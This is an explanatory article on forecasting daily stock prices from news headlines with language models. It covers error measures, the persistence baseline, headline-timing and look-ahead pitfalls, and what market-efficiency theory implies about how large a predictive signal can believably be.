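# Language Models Forecasting Daily Stock Prices from News Headlines: Error Measures and the Evidence for Predictive Signal

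## The forecasting task, the error measures and the persistence forecast

Forecasting a stock's price from news means estimating a share's future price from what companies and journalists have published about the firm. In the daily version, a researcher gathers the headlines that appeared up to a stated time, usually adds the stock's recent prices, and uses a model to predict the next closing price, the official price at the end of a trading day. Researchers worked on this problem long before large language models, the text-trained networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, made it easy to turn a headline into a number or directly into a forecast.

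Write $P_t$ for the closing price on day $t$ and $H_t$ for the headlines available when the forecast is due. The task is then to find a function $f$ such that

$$\hat P_{t+1} = f(H_t, P_t, P_{t-1}, \ldots)$$

comes close to the true $P_{t+1}$, where the hat marks a forecast. Two features of this formula cause most of the trouble in the literature. The last close, $P_t$, is usually among the inputs and is already very near the answer. And $H_t$ depends on a rule for deciding which headlines were available, which some studies leave vague.

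### How a language model enters the forecast

In the oldest of the three common designs, the language model only scores the sentiment of the headlines, and a separate network forecasts the price from those scores and past prices. Halder (2022), in *FinBERT-LSTM*, collected up to ten New York Times headlines a day and scored them with FinBERT, a small language model tuned to label financial text as positive, negative or neutral. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, then predicted the price from ten past closes of the NASDAQ-100 index and, as an eleventh input, the day's sentiment score. *Predicting Stock Prices with FinBERT-LSTM* (2024) uses four features, FinBERT's probabilities for the three labels and the closing price.

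A single score discards most of what a headline contains. Some designs keep more of it by having the language model convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Stock Price Prediction for Multiple Stocks Combined with News Fusion*, embedded all of the day's Taiwanese financial news, more than 200 articles on average. They used the target stock's name to weight the relevant articles, combined the result with 20 days of closing prices, and passed it through a second language model, whose weights they left unchanged, to predict the next close. *News Sentiment Embeddings for Stock Price Forecasting* (2025) uses OpenAI embeddings of more than 18,000 Wall Street Journal headlines to predict the next day's percentage change in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

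Prompting needs no separate network. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PriceSeer*, gave commercial models 249 past closes of a stock and, in some runs, up to ten news articles, and asked for the closing price three, five or ten trading days later. Instead of asking for a price, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave the model a company name and one headline and asked whether the news was good or bad for the stock in the short term. They coded the answers YES, UNKNOWN and NO as 1, 0 and −1. One of their examples shows why a language model might help. When the insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana, a data vendor's sentiment tool scored the headline as good for Humana (0.65), while GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders had lost a possible takeover premium.

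A system that receives past prices and must return a price can reach a small error by roughly copying the last close and ignoring the news. A system that answers only YES or NO can't use this shortcut, which is the important difference when judging results.

### Price levels, returns and four measures of error

A price level is an amount of money, such as 101.00 dollars. A return is the percentage change from one close to the next:

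$$r_t = \frac{P_t - P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}}$$

A forecast of the next day's return implies a forecast of its price, and vice versa, since $\hat P_{t+1} = P_t(1+\hat r_{t+1})$. On a chart, prices drift slowly, with each day's price close to the previous day's, while returns fluctuate around zero.

Let the error on day $t$ be $e_t = P_t - \hat P_t$. Over $n$ days, the usual measures are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2$$

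$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{e_t}{P_t}\right|$$

Mane and Kandasamy (2022), in *Stock Market Prediction Using Natural Language Processing*, list RMSE, MAE and MAPE as the standard metrics for models of this type. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error in dollars. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each error before averaging, so one error of 2 dollars counts as much as four errors of 1 dollar. Its square root, the RMSE, is in dollars again. A model trained to minimise MAE learns to forecast the median outcome, while one trained to minimise RMSE learns to forecast the mean (*A clustering approach to time series forecasting using neural networks*, 2020).

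The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual price, so errors can be compared between a 20-dollar stock and a 500-dollar one. The percentage also depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low. A forecast of 100 dollars for a stock that closes at 50 is a 100% error, but swapping the two prices makes it a 50% error. This asymmetry makes little difference for errors the size of daily price moves.

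Units often get too little attention. Liao and colleagues, for example, standardise prices by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation before they compute MAE and MSE. If a stock's standard deviation is 10 dollars, a miss of 1 dollar becomes an error of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. A reader who mistakes these figures for dollars will think the forecast is far better than it is.

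### The persistence forecast, and five days of arithmetic

The simplest possible forecast repeats the last price:

$$\hat P_{t+1} = P_t$$

This is the persistence forecast, which forecasters also call the naïve or no-change forecast. In terms of returns, it predicts zero every day. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, explain when nothing can beat it. Suppose each price equals the previous price plus a random step that averages zero and is independent of everything known so far:

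$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Such a series is a random walk without drift. Each step is unpredictable by construction, so the last price is the best available forecast, and any model that appears to do better over some stretch has been lucky. The literature on market efficiency examines whether real stock prices fit this description. Prices come close enough that Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, treat persistence as the minimum standard for any short-horizon forecast.

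The table below follows an invented stock that closed at 100.00 dollars on day 0. The model in it is invented too.

| Day | Actual close | Return | Persistence forecast | Error | Model forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.00 | +1.00% | 100.00 | +1.00 | 100.40 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 100.20 | −0.79% | 101.00 | −0.80 | 101.20 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 101.70 | +1.50% | 100.20 | +1.50 | 99.80 | +1.90 |
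| 4 | 101.20 | −0.49% | 101.70 | −0.50 | 101.60 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 102.40 | +1.19% | 101.20 | +1.20 | 101.50 | +0.90 |

The persistence forecast's absolute errors add up to 5.00, so its MAE is 1.00. Its squared errors add up to 5.58, so its MSE is 1.116. The model's absolute errors add up to 4.80, and its squared errors add up to 5.94.

| Measure | Persistence | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (dollars) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
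| MSE (dollars squared) | 1.116 | 1.188 |
| RMSE (dollars) | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| MAPE | 0.99% | 0.95% |

Both forecasts look excellent. The model has lower MAE and MAPE than the persistence forecast but higher MSE and RMSE, because squaring gives more weight to its one large error, on day 3. Five days are far too few to show which forecast is better. That would require significance tests on a much longer series.

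The persistence column also shows why the errors are small. The persistence forecast's error each day is that day's price change, so its MAPE is almost exactly the average size of the daily return. For a stock that typically moves 1% a day, repeating yesterday's price gives a MAPE of about 1%. Halder reports an "accuracy" defined as 1 minus MAPE, and on that scale persistence is 99.0% accurate here. A forecaster who named a price ten cents to the wrong side of the last close on all five days would get every direction wrong and still have an MAE of 1.10 and an accuracy of 98.9%.

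Charts are not much help in judging the accuracy of a persistence forecast. Plotted over several months, the forecast is the actual price line shifted one day to the right, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, although the error is the vertical gap. The forecast is also useless for trading, since it always predicts no change in price and so gives no reason to buy or sell. In *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) make this point to argue against judging forecasts by MSE, using today's close as the forecast for tomorrow.

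### When a headline counts as known

Regular trading in US stocks runs from 09:30 to 16:00 New York time, with a 13:00 close on a few short days. Between one close and the next open, companies publish much of their important news, and some investors trade on it after hours and before the open. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, split the day's return accordingly:

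$$1 + r^{\text{close to close}} = (1 + r^{\text{overnight}})(1 + r^{\text{intraday}})$$

For example, a stock closes at 100.00 on Monday, and at 16:05 the company raises its profit outlook. The stock opens at 103.00 on Tuesday and closes at 103.50. Its close-to-close return is 3.5%, of which 3% came overnight and about 0.5% after the open.

Suppose a researcher files the headline under its date, Monday, and has the model forecast from Monday's close. The model then has a headline published after that closing price was set, and the researcher credits it with forecasting the whole 3.5%. If the researcher instead gives the model the headline at its publication time and starts from the next open, the model has only 0.5% left to forecast.

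Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this effect by applying a mechanical rule to 2026 news about large US companies. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline reported an earnings beat or a raised outlook, and sold it short after an earnings miss or a lowered outlook. When headlines were joined to prices by calendar date and trades ran from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When headlines became available only at their publication time and trades started at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Trades on the 178 headlines published after the close account for the gap, earning 103.0 basis points each with the calendar-date join and losing 8.3 with publication times. The rule used no language model, so all of its apparent skill came from the calendar-date join.

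This problem is common. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample, about 82% of headlines came out before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m.

A less obvious error in a price-level study is to give the model headlines that are more recent than the price used in the persistence forecast. Suppose the model receives the outlook headline at 09:15 on Tuesday and forecasts a close of 103.00. Its error is 0.50, against 3.50 for a persistence forecast built on Monday's close. But the stock opened at 103.00, so repeating the opening price would also have given an error of 0.50, and the model has only described the overnight move. For a fair comparison, the latest headline and the latest price should come from about the same minute.

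Researchers have settled on a few rules for matching news to trading days. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) counts anything after 4 p.m. as the next day's news and pairs each day's news with the following day's return. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) collects headlines from one market close to the next and forecasts the trading day after that. *Enhancing Trading Performance Through Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) moves evening articles to the next trading day and pairs weekend stories with Monday's return. When a timestamp is rounded to the hour or day, Dehkordi and colleagues treat the article as available only from the end of that period, so that any error makes the news late rather than early.

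Other studies are less strict about the timing of text. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) assigns Reddit posts made after the close to the same calendar day, and cautions against treating the result as a strict real-time forecast. Halder dates news only by day and combines ten closes with the sentiment "on that day", which could mean the last day of the window or the day whose close the network predicts. If it means the day being predicted, the input may include reports written after the market closed.

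Correct timestamps do not remove every problem, because some headlines report the price move itself. Zhang and Zhang give the example "TSLA tumbled after the announcement", which a model can label negative only by repeating a fall that has already happened. Lopez-Lira and Tang drop headlines that their data vendor tags as reports of a stock's gain or loss. Even ordinary news tends to trail the price. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) tracked 4.57 million articles on roughly 3,000 US stocks and found that prices had moved 0.58% in the direction of the news between five days before publication and the close of publication day. Twenty days later, the move had shrunk to 0.20%. Part of the early move is anticipation, and part is journalists reporting moves that had already happened. When the researchers kept only first reports of each story, the early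 move around earnings news shrank from 1.41% to 1.02%.

A language model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain no text. Among the six models that Wang tested, the cutoffs range from December 2023 to June 2026. If the test period falls before a model's cutoff, its training data may include what happened to the stock. Headline timestamps cannot prevent this form of look-ahead bias.

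A low MAE or MSE on closing prices is therefore to be expected, with or without news. To show that headlines add predictive signal, a study must show that a forecast using them is more accurate than the last price from the same moment.

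## What market efficiency implies about predicting tomorrow's price

The persistence forecast is unbeatable if prices follow a random walk. The usual starting point for deciding whether they do is the efficient-markets hypothesis, which claims that prices already reflect the available information. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models, also uses the hypothesis in discussing why stock prices are so hard to forecast. The hypothesis has several versions, and they rule out different things.

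### Why a well-informed price moves unpredictably

Evidence that prices move randomly came before the theory of efficient markets. Fama's 1970 review, *Efficient Capital Markets*, recounts how Maurice Kendall examined weekly changes in nineteen indices of British industrial shares in 1953. Kendall concluded that each week's price looked like the previous one plus a random number. He expected economists to reject the idea, since a price that moves at random seems to have nothing to do with a company's prospects.

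Samuelson (1965, reprinted 2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, showed that good information can produce exactly this behaviour. Take a contract that will pay an uncertain amount $V$ on some later date, and let $\Phi_t$ stand for everything traders know on day $t$. Suppose they set the price at the payment they expect, leaving interest aside:

$$P_t = E(V \mid \Phi_t)$$

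Tomorrow they will know more and will set $P_{t+1} = E(V \mid \Phi_{t+1})$. But today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is simply today's best guess, so

$$E(P_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t) = P_t$$

For example, a contract that will pay either $120 or $80 with equal probability trades at $100. A crop report due tomorrow will raise the probability of the higher payment to 70% or lower it to 30%, moving the price to $108 or $92. Traders know the price is about to move by $8, but not in which direction. If the report were more likely to be good than bad, traders would already have bought, and the price today would be above $100.

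Samuelson then replaced the expected gain of zero with a constant average percentage gain. That version suits stocks better, because investors want to be paid for holding them.

### The three forms, and which one headlines test

Fama called a market efficient if prices "fully reflect" available information, and grouped tests of efficiency by the type of information they cover. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help predict future returns. Semi-strong tests check whether prices adjust quickly to public information such as earnings announcements. Strong-form tests check whether anyone, such as a company insider, has private information that the price does not yet reflect. Two decades later, in the sequel *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) renamed the categories tests for return predictability, event studies and tests for private information, but the older names are still used.

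Published headlines are public information. *The efficient markets hypothesis* (Collins) lists "stories in the media" among the information that a semi-strong efficient price reflects. Forecasting with a language model from correctly timed headlines therefore tests the semi-strong form, while forecasting with a network from past closing prices alone tests the weak form.

Fama shows that if nobody can predict excess returns from a body of information, nobody can predict them from any part of it either. Past prices are public, so a market that is semi-strong efficient is also weak-form efficient. If a model that uses both closing prices and headlines really does forecast better than the last price, it may have found a pattern in the closing prices alone. Only a second run without the headlines can show whether the headlines helped.

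Under semi-strong efficiency, prices move when news arrives. If a company raises its outlook at 16:05, for example, its stock might open 3% higher the next morning. The hypothesis rules out a further, predictable rise that someone could still profit from by buying after reading the headline.

The early evidence on this point was favourable. Fama describes a study he wrote with Fisher, Jensen and Roll of 940 stock splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959. A split gives shareholders more shares but not a larger claim on the company, though firms often split their shares when they expect to pay higher dividends. The researchers measured how far each stock's return departed from its normal relationship with the market. These abnormal returns accumulated over the 29 months before the split and then stopped, yet after 672 of the splits, dividends grew faster over the following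 year than the average for all stocks on the exchange. Investors had priced in the likely increase by the end of the split month, and the stocks fell back where it did not come. Buying after every split would therefore have earned no abnormal return.

### Random walk, martingale and no profit after costs

"Prices follow a random walk", "prices follow a martingale" and "nobody can beat the market" are claims of different strength, though papers on stock forecasting often treat them as the same. A forecasting result can contradict one without contradicting another.

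The random walk is the strongest. In Fama's notation, with $f$ for the probability distribution of the next return,

$$f(r_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t) = f(r_{t+1})$$

Nothing known today changes any feature of tomorrow's return, including how widely it might vary.

A martingale restricts only the average. In the strict sense, it is a price whose expected change is zero, as in Samuelson's derivation. For stocks, economists allow for the required return $\mu_t$, the average gain that investors demand for waiting and bearing risk:

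$$E(r_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t) = \mu_t$$

Fama calls the difference between the actual and the required return a "fair game" because its expected value is zero whatever the trader knows. At 8% a year and 252 trading days, the required return is about 0.03% a day, or 3 cents on a 100-dollar stock that typically moves by a dollar a day, so adding it to the persistence forecast barely changes the errors.

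Volatility illustrates the difference between a random walk and a martingale. Large daily price changes tend to follow large daily changes, but their direction looks random. Fama points out that this contradicts the random walk but not market efficiency. For example, a model given the headline "results due after tomorrow's open" can correctly predict a big move, but if it can't predict the direction, its best price forecast is still today's price plus 3 cents.

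The no-profit claim is weaker still, because it allows average returns to be predictable as long as acting on the prediction costs at least as much as it earns. Sidney Alexander's filter rules, which Fama reviews, are an example. A trader buys once a price has risen by a set percentage from its last low, then sells and goes short once it has fallen by the same percentage from its last high. With filters between 0.5% and 1.5%, these rules beat buying and holding, because very short price swings persisted slightly longer than would be expected by chance. But the rules required constant trading, and Fama and Blume found that clearing fees of about 0.1% for each purchase and sale erased the advantage, even for a floor trader who paid no commission.

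| Forecasting result | Contradicts a random walk? | Contradicts a martingale with a required return? | Contradicts "no profit after costs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MAE on closing prices, no better than persistence | No | No | No |
| Headlines predict the size of the next move but not its direction | Yes | No | No |
| Headlines predict average returns, but the gains are smaller than trading costs | Yes | Yes, unless the required return changed as well | No |
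| Trades that were possible at the time earn more than their costs and a fair reward for risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many headline studies report a small price error. This result belongs in the first row and is not evidence against any version of market efficiency.

### Every test of efficiency is also a test of a model of risk

The required return $\mu_t$ cannot be observed. A researcher who wants to show that returns are too high must first say how high they should be, which requires a theory of how investors price risk. If returns then look odd, either the market is inefficient or the theory is wrong, and the data do not show which. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, and Fama's 1991 review concludes from it that market efficiency cannot be tested by itself. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, refers to a "bad model" problem in the research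 but holds that important conclusions are still possible.

Suppose a portfolio built from headlines earns 5 basis points a day more than the market, or roughly 13% a year. The portfolio may be profiting from investors who are slow to react to news, or it may hold many companies that do badly in recessions, which investors will own only for a higher return.

The objection is weaker for large, sudden effects. If the normal required return is 0.03% a day, no sensible theory of risk explains a predictable gain of 3% on the day after a headline. This is why Fama considers event studies, which examine returns around dated announcements, the most direct evidence on efficiency. A headline strategy that earns a very small average gain over several years is much harder to interpret.

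Unpredictable daily returns do not prove that prices are right. Summers (1986) argued that the standard tests do not establish that prices rationally reflect fundamentals. Fama explains the reasoning with a stock whose true value never changes, while its price drifts away from that value and comes back very slowly. If 99% of any gap between price and value remains the next day, and the stock typically moves 1% a day, the price will typically be wrong by about 7%. Yet the correlation between one day's return and the next is only −0.005, far too small to detect in ten years of daily data.

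Such swings should reverse over several years, so economists looked for reversals. Fama and French found correlations of −0.25 to −0.4 in three- to five-year returns on diversified portfolios from 1926 to 1985, but the strong pattern disappeared when they dropped the years before 1941, so the question remained open. Because any reversal would take years, the next-day price of a badly priced stock can be almost as hard to predict as that of a correctly priced one.

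### Why some signal should exist, and why it tends to fade

Perfect efficiency undermines itself if information costs money. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, worked this out in a model with one safe and one risky asset. The risky asset pays

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon$$

where any trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, and nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. Traders who pay buy when $\theta$ is high and sell when it is low, so their trades push the information into the price. Other traders try to infer $\theta$ from the price for free. They succeed only partly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and moves the price for reasons unrelated to $\theta$.

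Now remove this random variation in supply. The price then reveals $\theta$ completely, and those who paid for it earn nothing in return. So nobody pays. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and a trader who did pay could profit from it. No stable outcome exists. With the random variation restored, the market settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Their solution, which assumes normally distributed variables and a particular attitude to risk, gives its size:

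$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac}$$

The left side compares the uncertainty of a trader who sees only the price with that of a trader who has paid for $\theta$, and $a$ measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If $ac$ is 0.05, the uninformed trader faces about 10.5% more variance. Halving the cost of information reduces the gap to about 5%.

A price can thus lag the news by about as much as it costs to find, read and act on the news. Fama's 1991 review adopts this as the economically sensible version of the hypothesis, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the gains from acting on it no longer exceed the costs. By this reasoning, cheap language models should weaken their own signal. When an analyst needed several minutes to score a headline, it made sense that prices left some reward for the work. Once many funds can score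 every headline within seconds for very little money, that reward should shrink.

Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that a stable pattern is unlikely to last, because forecasters constantly search for patterns and their trades move prices. The pattern will "self-destruct" once a large number of investors discover it. UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today’s Financial Markets is Possible* gives the example of investment companies that used helicopters to survey oil reserves and kept their advantage only until others copied them.

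A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, but Timmermann and Granger stress that a test of market efficiency must find trades that were profitable in real time. If a researcher runs a 2025 language model over headlines from 2010 and finds a profit, the result does not show that the market was inefficient in 2010, because nobody had the model then. It also does not show that the profit still exists, because such models are now widely available. The backtest can still reveal something about how prices incorporate text, provided that the model's forecasts do not rely on 2010 events memorized from its training data.

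### How far real prices depart from a random walk

Even early tests found small correlations between one day's return and the next. Fama's 1970 review lists these correlations for the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average over roughly 1957 to 1962. Twenty-two were positive, and eleven were more than twice their standard error. With 1,200 to 1,700 days per stock, however, a correlation of only 0.06 passes that threshold, and at that level yesterday's return explains 0.36% of the variation in today's. The average correlation was 0.026, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation.

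The best-known rejection of the random walk came from Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*. Their test compares the variance of returns over long and short periods. If successive returns are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so two-week returns should have twice the variance of one-week returns. The variance ratio over $q$ periods is

$$VR(q) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_{t+q-1})}{q\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t)}$$

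and a random walk gives a ratio of 1. For $q = 2$, the ratio is approximately 1 plus the correlation between one return and the next. Lo and MacKinlay used logarithmic returns, which add up exactly, and a version of the test that allows volatility to change over time. Volatility clustering alone could not produce a rejection.

"Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks" (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) applied a variance ratio test to 1,216 weeks of US data from September 1962 to December 1985. The two-week ratio is the variance of two-week returns divided by twice the variance of one-week returns, and it equals 1 when each week's return is uncorrelated with the next. For an index that gave every stock the same weight, the ratio was 1.30, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. Squaring that correlation gives the share of next week's variance that this week's return can predict, about 9%.

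| Series | Correlation of successive weekly returns | Predictable share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted index | 30% | 9% |
| Portfolio of the smallest fifth of companies | 42% | 18% |
| Portfolio of the largest fifth of companies | 14% | 2% |
| Single stocks, average of 625 | −3% | 0.1% |

Stale prices could explain part of the pattern. Some small stocks do not trade every day, so their recorded prices catch up with the market later, which makes the index look predictable. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that if 10% of stocks fail to trade on a given day, the spurious weekly correlation is 2.1%. Even if half of all stocks fail to trade, it reaches only 17%, so stale prices could not explain the observed correlation of 30%.

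The bottom row matters most for headline forecasting because these studies usually predict individual stocks. Lo and MacKinlay considered the single-stock correlations statistically and economically insignificant. Company-specific movements obscure a common predictable component in a single stock's returns, but they largely cancel out in a portfolio, where that component becomes visible. Fama's 1991 review likewise reports that in the early studies, the predictable part of short-horizon returns on individual stocks accounted for less than 1% of their variance, and that later work tends to confirm that this part is small.

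*Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices* (Yilmaz, 2004) applies variance-ratio tests to moving windows of weekly data from 1962 to 2003. Prices came closer to a random walk as companies grew larger and their shares became easier to trade, though this relationship weakened over the period. Trading has changed since these data were collected.

Lo and MacKinlay rejected the random walk, but they cautioned that this does not settle whether the market is efficient. Prices can depart from a random walk, and even from a martingale, in a market where everyone is rational, because the required return may change in a predictable way.

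### Drift after news

Evidence from past prices concerns the weak form of market efficiency. Post-news drift, the tendency of a price to keep moving in the direction of its first reaction to news, is directly relevant to forecasting from headlines.

The classic case is earnings. In *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (1989), Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas ranked US companies by how far their quarterly earnings were above or below expectations. Once the earnings were public, buying shares in the top tenth and selling short the bottom tenth would have earned about 4.2% in abnormal returns over the next 60 trading days, or about 18% a year.

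A 4.2% profit over 60 days is large for an investor, but it implies only a small change in a daily price forecast. Spread evenly, the 4.2% difference between the two extreme groups of stocks comes to 0.07% a day. A forecaster who knew about the drift and applied it perfectly would shift tomorrow's price forecast for a 100-dollar stock by 3 or 4 cents.

Wesley Chan's *Stock Price Reaction to News and No-News* (2003) used headlines to compare stocks that had appeared in the news with stocks that had made similar moves without identifiable news. Stocks with bad news kept drifting downwards, while extreme moves without news tended to reverse. Both patterns appeared mainly in smaller, less liquid stocks. Lopez-Lira and Tang, among others, have since reported drift using language models.

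Chan's comparison suggests a control that few headline studies include. If price moves with news continue and moves without news reverse, the presence of a headline carries some signal regardless of its content. Before crediting a language model with understanding the text, a study should compare the model's forecasts with forecasts based only on whether any story appeared.

Fama replied to this literature in *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1998). Apparent underreaction was about as common as apparent overreaction, which is what chance would produce in an efficient market. Most long-term anomalies also shrank or vanished under reasonable changes in method, such as a different model of required returns. The reply is strong against a long list of unrelated anomalies but weaker against price drift after earnings announcements, which Fama accepted had survived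 these checks.

Investors may leave such a profit uncollected because trading against a mispricing has costs and risks, known together as the limits to arbitrage. Short sellers must borrow shares, and shares of small companies can be expensive or impossible to borrow. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny added that professional traders mostly use other people's money. If a mispricing grows before it corrects, the traders' clients see losses and may withdraw funds just when the opportunity is greatest.

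Execution costs are easier to quantify. Zhang and Zhang estimated the extra cost of trading the stocks in the Russell 2000, an index of small US companies, during the last half hour of five trading days in October 2025. The mean was about 0.2% and the median about 0.1%. They also calculate that a strategy earning 0.30% a day before this cost would return 113% over a year with compounding, but 65% after paying 0.1% a day. A signal worth 0.07% a day would lose money if the trader had to pay such costs daily.

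### How much of a price move public news explains

Even an ideal reader of headlines would have limited success predicting prices if most price movements have little to do with headlines. In his 1988 paper *R²*, Richard Roll found that, even with hindsight, general economic influences and the returns of other companies in the same industry explained about 35% of the variation in large US stocks' monthly returns and 20% in their daily returns. If company news caused most of the remaining variation, these common influences should explain far more on days without such news. When Roll removed the dates around stories in the financial press, the explained share barely rose.

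Roll suggested that the rest could be explained by private information or by occasional frenzy unrelated to concrete information. An older result, summarised in Fama's 1991 review, is consistent with either explanation. French and Roll found that the hourly variance of stock prices was 13 times higher during trading hours than overnight in the working week, and 72 times higher than over weekends. They attributed the gap mainly to differences in the flow of information, and very little of it to pricing errors. Much of that information evidently reaches prices through trading.

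Roll's test records whether the press carried a story but ignores its content, so it treats routine and important news alike. A language model might separate the two better than a count of articles does, but it would still be explaining price moves after the fact, which is easier than forecasting them.

Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which participants saw the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* one day before publication and bet on whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall. They got the direction right in 51.5% of their bets. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust. The result partly reflects the participants' own judgement, and front pages contain little about single companies. Even so, the participants had the next day's news, which a forecasting model does not have.

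### What efficiency implies for a claim of forecasting skill

Market efficiency is most useful as a prior, a reasonable expectation about the size of an effect before looking at a study's results. Suppose a stock moves 1% on a typical day, and a model predicts the direction correctly with probability $h$, equally often on large and small moves. Following the model then gains an average of $(2h - 1) \times 1\%$ per day. The table shows this gain compounded over 252 trading days, before trading costs.

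| Hit rate | Average daily gain | Gain over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 55% | 0.10% | 29% |
| 60% | 0.20% | 65% |
| 70% | 0.40% | 173% |

A steady hit rate of 70% on a large, liquid stock would nearly triple an investor's money every year, in a market where well-funded competitors read the same headlines. Anyone who reports such a number has probably made a mistake with the timing, tested on data the model had already seen, or chosen the best of many attempts. A hit rate of 51% or 52% is believable, but distinguishing it from luck takes thousands of forecasts.

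The prior against predictability should be weaker for small companies and for stocks that are expensive to trade or sell short. Fewer investors follow their news, and higher costs discourage the trading that would remove any remaining signal. Chan's drift and the strongest of Lo and MacKinlay's correlations both appeared in such stocks. A real signal may still be too small to cover trading costs, so a study's forecasts for these stocks can be more accurate than the last price without contradicting the no-profit claim.

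These arguments don't prove that headlines carry no signal. Fama described full efficiency as an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true, and Grossman and Stiglitz showed why it cannot be true when information is costly. A model's failure to beat the persistence forecast doesn't confirm full efficiency either, because the model may be poor or the test too short to detect an effect of a few hundredths of a percent a day.

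## How a real signal would appear in MAE and MSE

An efficient market can still contain a signal worth a few hundredths of a percent a day. A signal of that size changes the average error of a price forecast by a fraction of a cent. A study can therefore miss a real signal, or report an improvement far larger than any believable signal could produce.

### From correlation to average error

Let $r$ be tomorrow's return, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and, ignoring drift, a mean of zero. Let $f$ be a forecast of that return, with standard deviation $s$ and also a mean of zero, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two. The persistence forecast sets $f = 0$, so its MSE is $\sigma^2$. For any other forecast, expanding the square gives

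$$E(r-f)^2 = \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma s + s^2$$

The middle term is what the forecast gains by moving with the return, and the last term is what it loses by moving at all. The total is smallest when $s = \rho\sigma$, and at that point

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The best forecast therefore varies much less than the returns. If a $100 stock has a daily volatility of 2% and the correlation is 0.05, the forecast price should typically differ from the last close by 10 cents, while the stock typically moves by $2.

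For this stock, persistence has an RMSE of 2.00 dollars. A forecast with a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ and the right scale has an RMSE of about 1.9975 dollars, a quarter of a cent lower. If returns are normally distributed, the MAE is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.798, times the RMSE, and the forecast gets the direction right with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

| Correlation with returns | RMSE (dollars) | MAE (dollars) | Hit rate |
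|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (persistence) | 2.0000 | 1.5958 | – |
| 0.02 | 1.9996 | 1.5954 | 50.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.9975 | 1.5938 | 51.6% |
| 0.10 | 1.9900 | 1.5878 | 53.2% |
| 0.20 | 1.9596 | 1.5635 | 56.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.7321 | 1.3820 | 66.7% |

A weak correlation barely reduces the errors because the reduction depends on the correlation's square. A study that rounds its errors to the nearest cent would report the same RMSE for persistence and for a forecast with a correlation of 0.05.

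The formula can also be used in reverse to check large claims. If a model's RMSE on next-day prices is 10% below that of persistence, then $1-\rho^2$ is at most 0.81 and the correlation is at least 0.44. With normal returns, such a model would get the direction right about 64% of the time, which is too often to be believable for a large, liquid stock.

### When a real signal loses to persistence

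Few forecasts have exactly the right scale. Suppose a forecast has real signal but is $k$ times too large, so that $s = k\rho\sigma$. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2\left(1 + k(k-2)\rho^2\right)$$

At $k = 2$ the forecast is only as accurate as persistence, and at larger $k$ it is less accurate. The table continues the example of the 100-dollar stock with a correlation of 0.05.

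| Scale of the forecast ($k$) | Typical distance from last close | RMSE (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 1.9975 |
| 2 | 20 cents | 2.0000 |
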